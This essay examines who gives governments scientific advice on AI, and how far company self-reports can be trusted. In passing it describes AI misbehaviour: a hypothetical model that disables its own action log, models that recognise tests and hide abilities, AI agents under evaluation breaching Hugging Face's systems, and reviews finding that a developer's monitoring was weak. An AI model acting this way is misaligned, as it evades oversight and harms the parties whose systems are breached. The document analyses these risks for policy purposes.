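# Independent scientific advice for governments on AI

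## What scientific advice to governments is and who gives it on AI

Governments seek scientific advice when a decision depends on facts that ministers and officials cannot establish for themselves, such as how far the climate will warm or whether a chemical damages the ozone layer. On artificial intelligence (AI), governments need to know what the newest systems can do, what harm those systems cause or might cause, and how well the available safeguards work. This advice comes from the companies that build the systems, state testing institutes, private testing organisations, and international groups of experts. The best-known international groups are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel), whose 40 members the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026, and the team behind the International AI Safety Report, a roughly yearly review of research on the most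 capable systems. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

### Assessment, testing, lobbying and regulation

Both groups write scientific assessments, in which experts review existing research in a structured way to inform decisions and run no new experiments. The UN General Assembly resolution that created the UN AI Panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits the panel's members to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The countries at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, had accepted the same limit in 2023 for what became the International AI Safety Report. In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the summit's chair promised a summary of the best existing work "rather than producing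 new material". The idea came from climate science. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), Suleyman and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt pointed out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does no fundamental research of its own and gathers what others have found.

A review can compare studies with different findings, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) did for jobs in its preliminary report. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms. In Denmark, researchers found effects close to zero on employment, hours and wages. A minister who had read only one of these studies would have misjudged how settled the question is. The panel took the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That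 interpretation is reasonable, but the studies may also differ in whom they counted and how. The panel listed labour-market effects among the questions on which it could not yet draw a confident conclusion.

Testing AI models is different from assessing the evidence about them. A tester runs a particular model and reports what happened, while an assessor reads what many testers have published, asks whether the results agree, and judges how far to rely on them. The two jobs overlap slightly. For the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on new research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and by the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios. In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) outlined an assessment body for AI that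 would help produce agreed metrics where none existed.

A lobbyist looks for evidence that favours the outcome a client wants, while a scientific assessor should also report inconvenient evidence and say where evidence is missing. The two can look alike to a ministry, since both submit long documents with experts' names on them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that without independence, the UN AI Panel would be hard to tell apart from the many interest groups already active in AI policy.

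Regulators can compel companies to act, a power that no assessment body has. In June 2026, as Tucker and colleagues recount, the US Department of Commerce used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide, and the suspension lasted 18 days. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*, does not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. Assessments are usually expected to be policy-relevant but not prescriptive, which means they may describe the probable results of each choice but leave the decision to governments.

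That rule is hard to keep. In the same preliminary report, the UN AI Panel called a UN-based platform for talks among developers, states and scientists "one promising option", which is arguably a mild recommendation.

### Frontier models and the tests people run on them

Most of this advice concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks rather than only one, such as reading mammograms or playing chess. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Few organisations can afford to train one. According to the UN AI Panel's figures, private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Of the notable models, 59 came from institutions in the United States, 35 from those in China, and 13 from the rest of the world.

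An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues include tests run before and after release, and tests of how easily someone can break a model's safeguards. People also call such tests "assessments", which can be confusing. When UN News (2026) reports that AI companies conduct many safety assessments themselves, it means evaluations of single models rather than reviews like those the UN AI Panel writes.

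Benchmarks, the most familiar kind of evaluation, are fixed sets of tasks with a common way of scoring, so that anyone can compare models. GPQA Diamond consists of science questions at doctoral level. The UN AI Panel reported in July 2026 that the best models answered around 95% of them correctly, up from 36% in 2023. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, top scores rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. A benchmark becomes less useful as scores approach the maximum, because it can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one.

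Other evaluations have no set of correct answers. Testers may give an AI agent (a system that can plan and act on its own, using tools) a long job and watch how it proceeds. Or they may ask whether a model would give a novice real help in building a biological weapon. Such results matter even though they are often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way.

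A company usually publishes the results of its own tests of a model in a system card, generally on the day the model is released. The company picks most of the tests and writes the text. A frontier safety framework is a separate document in which a company sets out in advance what it will do if a model reaches some dangerous level of ability. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

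All of these documents relate to what both international groups call the evidence dilemma. A government that waits for firm evidence about a new AI risk may act too late, but one that acts early must rely on weak evidence and may entrench measures that do not work.

### Who advises governments now

The four kinds of source differ in how close their authors stand to the models and in who can call them to account.

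| Source | Examples | What its authors can see | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | System cards, safety frameworks | Nearly everything about the company's own models, little about rivals' unreleased ones | The company's management and owners, and regulators where a law requires disclosure |
| Government AI institutes | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Public models, any further access and test data that companies offer, and some disclosures that laws require | Their own national government |
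| Private evaluators | METR, Apollo Research | Public models, and others on terms the developer sets | Their boards and funders |
| International assessment bodies | UN AI Panel, International AI Safety Report | Published research, including work from the other three kinds of source | The governments that gave them a mandate, which do not approve the text |

The table runs from the bodies closest to the models to those furthest away. At the closest end, according to the UN AI Panel, companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. State institutes are supposed to narrow this gap between developers and governments. The UK government (2023) launched the first version of its institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, around the time of the Bletchley summit. At the summit, according to the UK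 government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the European Union met ten AI firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to discuss testing.

The kinds of source draw on each other. For example, the UN AI Panel told governments that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The measurement comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator in California, which compares what AI agents can finish with the time skilled people need for the same tasks. An official in a country with no testing institute can therefore learn about companies' models from a panel that relies on METR's tests. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel warns against developers' self-assessment but bases its own claims about capabilities on evidence from developers or people close to them. The panel runs no tests, so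 it has to use the evidence there is, but they are right that it should explain how it accounts for where that evidence comes from.

People from different categories also work on the same report. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body, shares the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed a draft of the 2026 edition, and a researcher from Apollo Research was in its writing group, though the writers kept full discretion over the content.

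### From the 2023 proposal to the first UN brief

In the autumn of 2024, *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI site, still described the field as a patchwork with no AI equivalent of the IPCC.

- 19 October 2023: Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Schmidt called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. Eight days later Suleyman and colleagues, now including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, published a list of design principles for it.
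- 1–2 November 2023: governments met at Bletchley Park and agreed to support an international report on the science of frontier AI. The UK government, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair it.
- January 2025: Bengio's team published the first full International AI Safety Report. The second followed in February 2026.
- 26 August 2025: the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which established the UN AI Panel and confined its work to non-military AI. The Assembly had decided in principle to create a panel in September 2024.
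- February 2026: the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members for three years. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the vote as 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.
- 1 July 2026: the panel released the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, five days before governments opened their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in May 2027.
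- 21 September 2026: the panel released its first thematic brief, a shorter paper on a single issue. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced it. The subject was an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Independence from companies and from states

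Nearly everyone in this history promises independence, which Tucker and colleagues divide into independence from industry and independence from states. An assessment is independent of industry to the extent that no AI company picks or pays the experts, shapes the text or decides which evidence they may see. It is independent of states to the extent that no government instructs the experts, edits their findings or can punish them for unwelcome findings by cutting their funding or refusing to reappoint them.

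An adviser can be independent of companies without being independent of states, and vice versa. The staff of a government AI institute don't answer to any company's shareholders, but they work for a state with its own interests in the AI industry. A company's safety team may take no orders from any government but still depend on the company for its salaries. Governments approve the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers, the short version of each report, line by line, so the summary is not independent of states, however that affects its authority.

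In 2023, Suleyman and colleagues called for a body free of both commercial bias and political interference, although several of them had run AI or technology companies. The UN AI Panel has formal protection from government influence. Its members promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. But states appointed the members, and the donors its secretariat thanks are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund. Tucker and colleagues note that the fund's wealth comes from the technology sector, but add that this is not evidence of capture.

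A panel's independence depends on its sources of information as well as its funding and appointments. Even if a panel paid its experts from a neutral fund, barred company employees and published without any government's approval, its members would still learn most of what they know about an unreleased model from the company that built it.

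## The argument for a source that no company or state controls

A minister may ask why anyone should set up an independent panel if it, too, has to rely on companies for much of its evidence. The argument for setting one up has five steps.

1. Governments have to make decisions about AI.
2. The people who know most about the systems have a stake in those decisions.
3. Most states cannot check what those people tell them.
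4. States that distrust one another will not accept one another's findings.
5. A shared, impartial source would therefore be valuable to all of them, and no single state will supply it.

Few people would dispute that governments must decide or that AI companies care about the outcome, but the argument's claims about distrust and supply hold only in weaker forms.

### Governments decide with or without advice

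Hospitals, banks and police will buy AI systems even if their government passes no AI law, so passing none is also a decision. A government cannot leave that decision to the countries where developers have their headquarters, because people can use a model from almost anywhere and the damage from accidents or misuse can cross borders. For this reason, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, doubted that national rules would manage the risks even inside the country that makes them.

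Opponents of regulation can accept this step. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted politicians to learn what AI is and what its main risks are before they "charge head first into over-regulating". A government that prefers not to regulate AI also needs evidence that this is safe.

### The best-informed people have a stake

Developers know how they trained a model, how it behaved in unpublished tests, and what they plan to release next. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent third parties assess. It concludes that without a similar arrangement for AI, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

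A source with a stake in the matter can still be accurate, and a company that wants customers to trust it has a reason to be. But the same company may exaggerate what its model can do when it is looking for investors, and play down the dangers when a legislature is considering a licensing law. It may instead play up the dangers if it expects strict rules to hurt smaller rivals more. A minister usually can't tell from outside which of these is happening, and that is reason enough to want a source that no company or state controls.

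The same suspicion applies to the people who made the argument well known. In October 2023 Suleyman was running Inflection AI, a chatbot company he had co-founded, and Schmidt was one of its investors. Their co-signatory Amodei ran Anthropic. Several of Ho's co-authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

None of this refutes their argument, since a reader can check each step without trusting anyone who proposed it. It is a reason, though, to look closely at the parts of their design that suit companies. Suleyman and colleagues wanted a body that would "respect and protect corporate intellectual property" and avoid acquiring any power to regulate. Both principles have a good justification, because companies would share more with such a body. But a company that hoped to look cooperative and stay unregulated would have asked for the same things. The way to tell these motives apart is to see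 how much companies share.

### What most states can check

The most quoted figure on unequal capacity is that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The UN AI Panel attributes this figure to the UN's trade and development agency. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

The figure of 118 measures attendance more than skill. A country could send a delegate to every meeting and still be unable to test a model, while an absent country might have excellent computer scientists. The claim about "most states" is safe without that figure, because other findings bear more directly on whether states can check what they hear. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining 10%. The panel found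 that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology. Testing a model takes much less hardware than training one, so the shortage of staff, and of access to the models, probably matters more here than the shortage of chips.

These states can rely on another country's test results only up to a point. The panel notes that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Safeguards may also miss local kinds of misuse, such as the panel's example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. An institute in London or Washington has little reason to look for these problems.

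An assessment body would give these states an interpretation of other people's tests by experts with no product to sell. It would not give them the means to run their own tests, and they would still need officials who could understand the experts' findings. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, compares today's policymakers to people regulating road safety without agreed speed limits, crash tests or even a definition of a car. Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and civil society groups. Her comparison supports the case for better advice, but a panel that only reviews research can't test AI systems. She therefore wants the UN AI Panel to work with the network of government AI institutes so that they can agree on what to measure and how.

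### Distrust between states

There is less direct evidence for this step than for the others. The best comes from studies of environmental advice. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examines two attempts to get people to use forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall. On US-affiliated Pacific islands, a forecasting centre worked through local water, farming and emergency agencies, which supplied data and said what information they needed. Local managers found the forecasts believable and the process fair. In southern Africa, an institute based at Columbia University and funded by a US agency took on part of the same role. It struggled as a foreign organisation and needed local institutions to vouch for its work.

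The United States and the countries of southern Africa were not strategic rivals. If weather forecasts from a reasonably friendly country meet resistance, findings about a strategic technology from an adversary will probably meet more. This is a modest inference, though it draws on a different field.

A state can still accept a rival's result when its own scientists can reproduce it. If a laboratory in Boston finds a flaw in a model that anyone can download, a laboratory in Beijing can run the same test the next day. Distrust matters most when only the tester had access to the model, as with a frontier model before release, and these tests produce the evidence that governments most want.

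Scientists from rival states can also agree when their governments do not. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brought together Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, the former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang and others. They met in England in 2023, and then in Beijing and Venice in 2024, where they reached their most substantive consensus yet. Chinese and Western experts can therefore settle on a common text, which supports the case for a shared body. But these scientists chose to attend, so they were probably readier to agree than a state-appointed panel would be.

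### Why no single state will supply it

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can stop people who haven't paid from using it. A published assessment has both properties. After Kenya's officials read it, it remains just as available to Peru's, who can read it even if their government didn't help pay for it.

States tend to undersupply goods of this kind. Suppose that an assessment costs $20 million a year and is worth $1 million a year to each of 100 states. Together they would spend $20 million to gain $100 million. But any state that paid alone would spend $20 million to gain $1 million, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. The problem is worse when harm crosses borders, because a state that uses the assessment to prevent an accident also protects its neighbours, and it has little reason to count their benefit when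 it decides what to pay.

This reasoning does not rule out a state paying. A rich state may value an assessment at more than it costs, and the UK has paid for one, the International AI Safety Report, according to Finlay. The fifth step is therefore false if "it" means a good international review of the research.

A single state cannot convince others that it does not control the result unless it gives up some control, as the UK partly did when it commissioned the report. Thirty countries, the OECD, the European Union and the UN nominated members of the report's advisory panel. A sole funder can also change its mind after an election. And a state that pays for its own knowledge of AI may prefer to keep it secret, so that other states gain nothing. This step in the argument therefore holds only in a weaker form, which is that states cannot count on any one of them to keep paying for an assessment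 that the others will believe. When the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its report, Secretary-General António Guterres called it science "drawn from every region, and available to every government". Open availability makes the UN panel's report a public good, and the panel's wide membership should help other states to believe it.

The argument for a source that no company or state controls doesn't require that there be only one. Two teams that work separately can catch each other's mistakes, and a lobby that wants to influence the result has to influence both. A single authoritative body could also give an error more weight than it deserves. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, calls even the IPCC's reports "supposedly authoritative".

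Competition among advisers works best, however, when governments can judge the advice. A ministry with no technical staff may be unable to tell which of two conflicting reports is better, and it will be tempted to cite whichever suits its plans. Bommasani (2025) observes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that parallel efforts can also divide expert opinion when the aim is a collective view, although he allows that they may be useful. Finlay lists a research agenda written in Singapore and a forthcoming safety report from the global South alongside the UK-funded report, and asks for coherence among them rather than a merger.

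It seems sensible to have many competing studies and a small number of assessments, written by people who are independent of each other. The two existing international groups are less of a check on each other than they look, because some of the same people worked on both. Besides Bengio, four members of the UN AI Panel contributed to the 2025 International AI Safety Report: Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf.

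### What the proponents asked for

Suleyman and Schmidt started from the premise that lawmakers know too little about AI. They proposed an International Panel on AI Safety, run by computer scientists rather than diplomats or political appointees, that would tell governments which models existed, what they could do, who was deploying them, and where they might be in three years. They thought the panel could avoid conflicts of interest by not doing original research or proposing policy. That is too optimistic, because a scientist who holds shares in an AI company also has a conflict of interest when she summarises other people's research.

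They and their five co-signatories limited the subject to safety and security and left other questions to other forums. They also asked for stable funding that would allow "complete analytic independence", but listed how to obtain long-term money as a matter for further discussion.

Ho and ten colleagues, including Bengio, had published their version three months earlier. They proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, which would study subjects including AI's benefits and their distribution as well as its dangers. They worried less about lawmakers than about experts, who disagreed widely about what advanced AI would bring. They feared this disagreement would delay joint action on risks that states had to address in advance. They also wanted a clear buffer between the scientists and the officials who would use the findings.

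They judged the aim worthwhile in most circumstances, but warned that a commission with broad political representation "may not be able to build scientific consensus effectively". The latest IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. AI experts also had no established discipline like climate science to protect them from political pressure. Faster and less formal panels might be necessary.

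Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues proposed a way around this problem in a 2024 report for the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford AI Governance Initiative. Under their plan, as summarised in *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, the UN would bring governments together on the broad policy questions and accept that this would be slow. A separate organisation would assess the extreme risks of powerful systems, report more often and feed its findings into the UN's work. The two current international groups roughly match this plan.

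In July 2026 the UN AI Panel, arguing for the kind of work it does, gave three reasons why governments needed independent assessment at that time: AI was outpacing earlier expert reviews and the regulatory cycle, developers were setting their own risk thresholds, and countries were adopting contradictory rules. Only the point about thresholds is an argument for independence. Fast progress calls for frequent reports, which a company laboratory might well produce sooner. Contradictory rules can arise even when governments accept the same facts, because they care about different things.

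The panel also said it should do this work because it is the only standing UN body with a mandate to assess AI regularly, the UN is in its view the foremost forum for risks that cross borders, and its mandate is scientific, not political. It expects this scientific character to make its findings "resilient to political cycles", but after one report it is too early to know whether that is right.

### Whether researchers disagree too much

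Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, takes seriously the objection that AI researchers are too divided for any assessment to help, but he disagrees with it. In 2025, he noted, some experts expected AI to displace human labour entirely by 2027, while others saw an important but normal technology. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before years of work within the IPCC brought them to a consensus. He adds that people who disagree about the future can still agree on better measurements, or on what evidence would settle a dispute. For example, many experts who disagree about the danger of openly releasing a model agree that the right question is how much the release adds to existing risk.

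The comparison with climate is encouraging but not conclusive, since climate scientists had a slower-moving subject and much more research to draw on. A better reply is that an assessment can help without a consensus. A minister who hears a confident prediction from a company and the opposite from a campaign group gains a good deal from learning that specialists are split, and on which points. The UN AI Panel's mandate covers disagreements as well as consensus, and its members affirmed only "broad" agreement with their first report.

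The objection does somewhat weaken the promise of impartiality. When specialists are deeply divided, the choice of panel members can determine the panel's findings. Governments will then argue, with good reason, about the membership.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

An impartial source is of little use if nobody acts on its findings. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), Cash and colleagues examined why decision-makers use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. They reviewed earlier research, held workshops with practitioners, and compared cases in water management, El Niño forecasting, farm research and Atlantic fisheries. They found that advice tends to work when its audience sees it as credible, salient and legitimate all at once. Credible advice meets scientific standards. Salient advice is relevant to a choice the audience faces and arrives in time.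 Legitimate advice comes from a fair process that took the audience's concerns into account.

Advice can fail if it lacks any one of these. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was scientifically credible, but the countries it was written for had little interest in the questions it covered and largely ignored it. In the early years of the IPCC, developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists and perspectives. In the late 1990s, several groundwater districts in Texas were ready to limit pumping from a shrinking aquifer but had no credible and relevant model to help them persuade local people. In Nebraska, by contrast, farmers and state officials chose the questions, federal and university scientists built the model, and local technicians measured the wells.

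Strengthening one of these qualities can weaken another. When officials help to choose the questions, the answers become more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science. Scientists who exclude officials protect their credibility, but may then answer questions that officials did not ask. If scientists exclude sceptics to maintain standards, the sceptics' governments may call the process unfair. Sometimes one step can improve all three qualities, as when scientists from poorer countries bring knowledge that a panel lacked.

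The designs for an AI panel involve the same trade-offs. The narrow focus that Suleyman and colleagues proposed would suit governments worried about frontier models but offer little to a ministry that wants to know whether AI can help its farmers. The UN AI Panel covers farming, health, child safety and much else, so more governments can use its work, but its 40 members can give each subject less attention. Using confidential company data would improve a report's evidence but make its conclusions harder for readers to check.

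Cash and colleagues offer no formula for balancing the three qualities. All three are perceptions, and a researcher who judges them partly by whether people used the advice will always find that a neglected report lacked at least one. This weakness makes the framework more useful for listing the ways advice can fail than for predicting when it will succeed.

### Whether a scientific society could do the job

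Bommasani would give a large part of this work to NeurIPS, the leading annual conference on AI research. He distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a scientific consensus from it. Writing before the UN AI Panel existed, he considered the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available but saw no institution forming a consensus. More than 16,000 people from many countries and disciplines attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and researchers already respect it. He suggests starting small, with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of opinion before and after the conference.

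He also chose topics that suit researchers. EU law requires the developers of the most powerful models to run evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", and someone has to decide which ones qualify. Experts also disagree about whether the computing power used to train a model is a good guide to whether a law should cover it. Both questions depend heavily on technical knowledge, so a conference of specialists may answer them better than a panel of 40.

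But NeurIPS is not independent of companies. Bommasani acknowledges that it relies heavily on the AI industry for money and that industry people are prominent among its leaders and attendees. He thinks rules like those for reviewing papers can manage the problem, but that seems doubtful. A reviewer with a conflict over one paper can pass it to a colleague, whereas a conference that depends on AI companies has a conflict over almost every AI policy it might discuss.

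States also had influence over NeurIPS, the AI research conference. Baptista reported for Reuters that in March 2026 NeurIPS announced it would bar papers from any institution under US sanctions, because the Californian foundation that runs it had to obey US law. The rule affected Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. China's main science association stopped funding researchers who wanted to attend. Senior researchers resigned from roles at the conference, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

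NeurIPS reversed the rule within days, apologised, and explained that it had meant to apply only a narrower list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. So US law had not required the wider ban. *The AI Science Separation* (The Wire China, April 2026) found that the fallout had persisted despite the reversal. A scientific society in any country could make a similar mistake, and its members abroad would have little say. NeurIPS could still survey its researchers on which evaluations they trust and pass the results to an international panel. This would use their expertise without asking rival governments to accept NeurIPS's authority.

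## What companies' own reports can and cannot tell a government

A survey of NeurIPS researchers might show which evaluations specialists trust, but companies would still run most of those evaluations. Governments then read the results in a system card or, more often, hear about them from someone who has read one. Information can be lost at every stage, even if nobody lies.

### From a company's test to a minister's desk

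In a hypothetical test, a company's testers give a new model 50 long programming jobs. In three of them, the model switches off the log of its own actions because logging slows the work down. A minister deciding whether the tax office may use this model would want to know that.

The company picks the tests, so the testers found this only because a colleague thought of combining long jobs with a slow log. A reader of the system card can see what the company looked for but not what it never considered, and even a conscientious company will miss things. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify most ways a system might fail, while general-purpose AI works in settings too open-ended for that.

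The company also sets the danger threshold. Its safety framework might treat tampering with logs as serious only if the model does it to conceal something, so three cases of tampering to save time wouldn't count. Real thresholds leave similar room for argument. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

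A company's thresholds can also change between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. An update may well be an improvement, since an old threshold can turn out to measure the wrong thing. Still, an official who compares two reports has to check that "below the threshold" meant the same in both.

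The company also decides what happens when a model crosses a risk threshold. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety, complained that Anthropic's revised policy drops its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

An accurate test result can still be misleading about how a model behaves in ordinary use. Suppose the testers reword the model's instructions, repeat the 50 jobs and see no tampering. The new wording may not have fixed the problem, because a model that tampers with its log in 5% of jobs would still get through 50 of them cleanly about one time in thirteen. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a deeper problem, which is that some models can recognise a test and may hide a dangerous ability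 while it lasts. Models may also have memorised published answers, which makes them look more capable than they are.

The company then decides what to publish. It might leave out the first 50 jobs because the second 50 used the version it will sell. That choice is defensible, but it removes the only sign that anything was wrong.

Companies also choose how to word the results they publish. If a company writes "rare instances of overeager behaviour" instead of "three in 50", an official can't compare the result with a rival's. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. They do report scores on tests of alignment (how far a model's aims match what its developers intended), but she finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to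 do well on those tests.

By now the minister's briefing contains one line stating that the company tested the model before release and judged the risk to be low. The line is accurate, but the minister has never heard about the log.

### When silence reveals the truth

Economists have argued that we should not expect companies to hide bad news, because a company that does so gives itself away. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently made this argument about sellers who know more than their customers.

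Suppose ten companies' models have safety scores from 1 to 10, one at each score, and each company can prove its score at no cost. If all ten keep quiet, a customer assumes each has the average score, 5.5, so the companies with scores of 6 or more gain by publishing. Customers can then tell that the silent companies score 5 or less, with an average of 3, so the companies at 4 and 5 publish as well. The average among the rest falls to 2, so the company at 3 publishes, and then the company at 2. Only the company at 1 stays silent, and customers can infer its score.

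If AI companies were in this position, a government would need no disclosure laws, because it could assume the worst about anything a company left out. But the argument holds only if customers know that the company has a result to hide.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) dropped that requirement. Suppose that scores run evenly from 0 to 100 and that half the companies never ran the test. A silent company may be hiding a bad score or may have no score. Customers who reason correctly will value a silent company at about 41, because the silent group mixes untested companies, which average 50, with companies hiding their scores, which average about 21. Any company that scored below 41 can therefore stay silent and be valued above its actual score.

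If a system card doesn't mention whether a model helps people forge medical records, readers face the problem Dye described. They can't tell whether the company found something alarming or never tested for it. If they assumed the worst about every omission, they would condemn every model, because no company can test for everything.

People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory experiment in which one player knew a number and could reveal it or stay silent, and another had to guess it. The guessers knew that the number existed and that the other player wanted a high guess. They still guessed too high when the other player stayed silent, so that player gained by hiding low numbers. A busy ministry is probably no better at judging what a company leaves out of its report.

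### What three clean results are worth

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model. A government thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A test flags a dangerous model 40% of the time and a safe one 5% of the time. The company publishes three clean results.

If those were the only tests run, the results are reassuring. A dangerous model has a 60% chance of passing one test and a 0.6³, or about 22%, chance of passing all three. A safe model has a 0.95³, or about 86%, chance of passing all three. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 43 of them pass, while 800 are safe and 686 pass. So 43 of the 729 models that pass, or about 6%, are dangerous.

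Now suppose the company ran ten tests and published the best three. A dangerous model has a 99% chance of passing at least three of the ten, and a safe one is practically certain to. Almost every company could therefore publish three clean results, whether or not its model was dangerous, so the government learns almost nothing from them. The probability that the model is dangerous stays just under 20%.

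| What the government learns | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Three clean results, from the only three tests | 6% |
| Three clean results, equally likely to be the only three or the best three of ten | 14% |
| Three clean results, known to be the best three of ten | Just under 20% |
| All ten results, four of them flags | 98% |

The last two rows can describe the same model. A dangerous model would fail four out of ten tests on average, which would still leave the company with six passing results to choose from.

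The middle row matters most in practice, because a government rarely knows how many tests a company ran. An honest company that ran three tests and published all three then gets less credit than it deserves, because readers cannot tell it apart from a company that chose which results to publish. Honest companies would therefore themselves benefit from a rule requiring every company to list its tests before running them.

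The calculation also assumes that the three tests are independent. If they are so alike that a model which passes one will pass them all, three clean results give no more evidence than one, and the probability falls only to 14%. If a dangerous model could recognise tests and behave well in all of them, clean results would be no evidence of safety, however many the company published.

### What the public version of a report left out

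The UN AI Panel found that developers choose most of the test data government experts see, but it gave no figure for how much the missing data would change a reader's mind. The best evidence on this comes from outsiders who have read both a company's public report and the internal version.

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic argues at length about how much catastrophic harm its models, including some unreleased ones, could cause. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions during the company's checks.

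Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a rise in risk.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The overall conclusion stayed the same, so a minister who read only the public report would have been right about the level of risk in July but would have trusted the monitoring too much. Monitoring matters more as models become more capable, because an assurance that relies on a model's limitations no longer holds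 once a later model lacks them.

This is one review of one report, and the reviewers ran no tests of their own, but it fits with METR's other work that year. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the February report's argument that the catastrophic risk from a model automating research was very low. The reviewers did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. By May, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Outside review can therefore improve a company's report, at least when the company cooperates.

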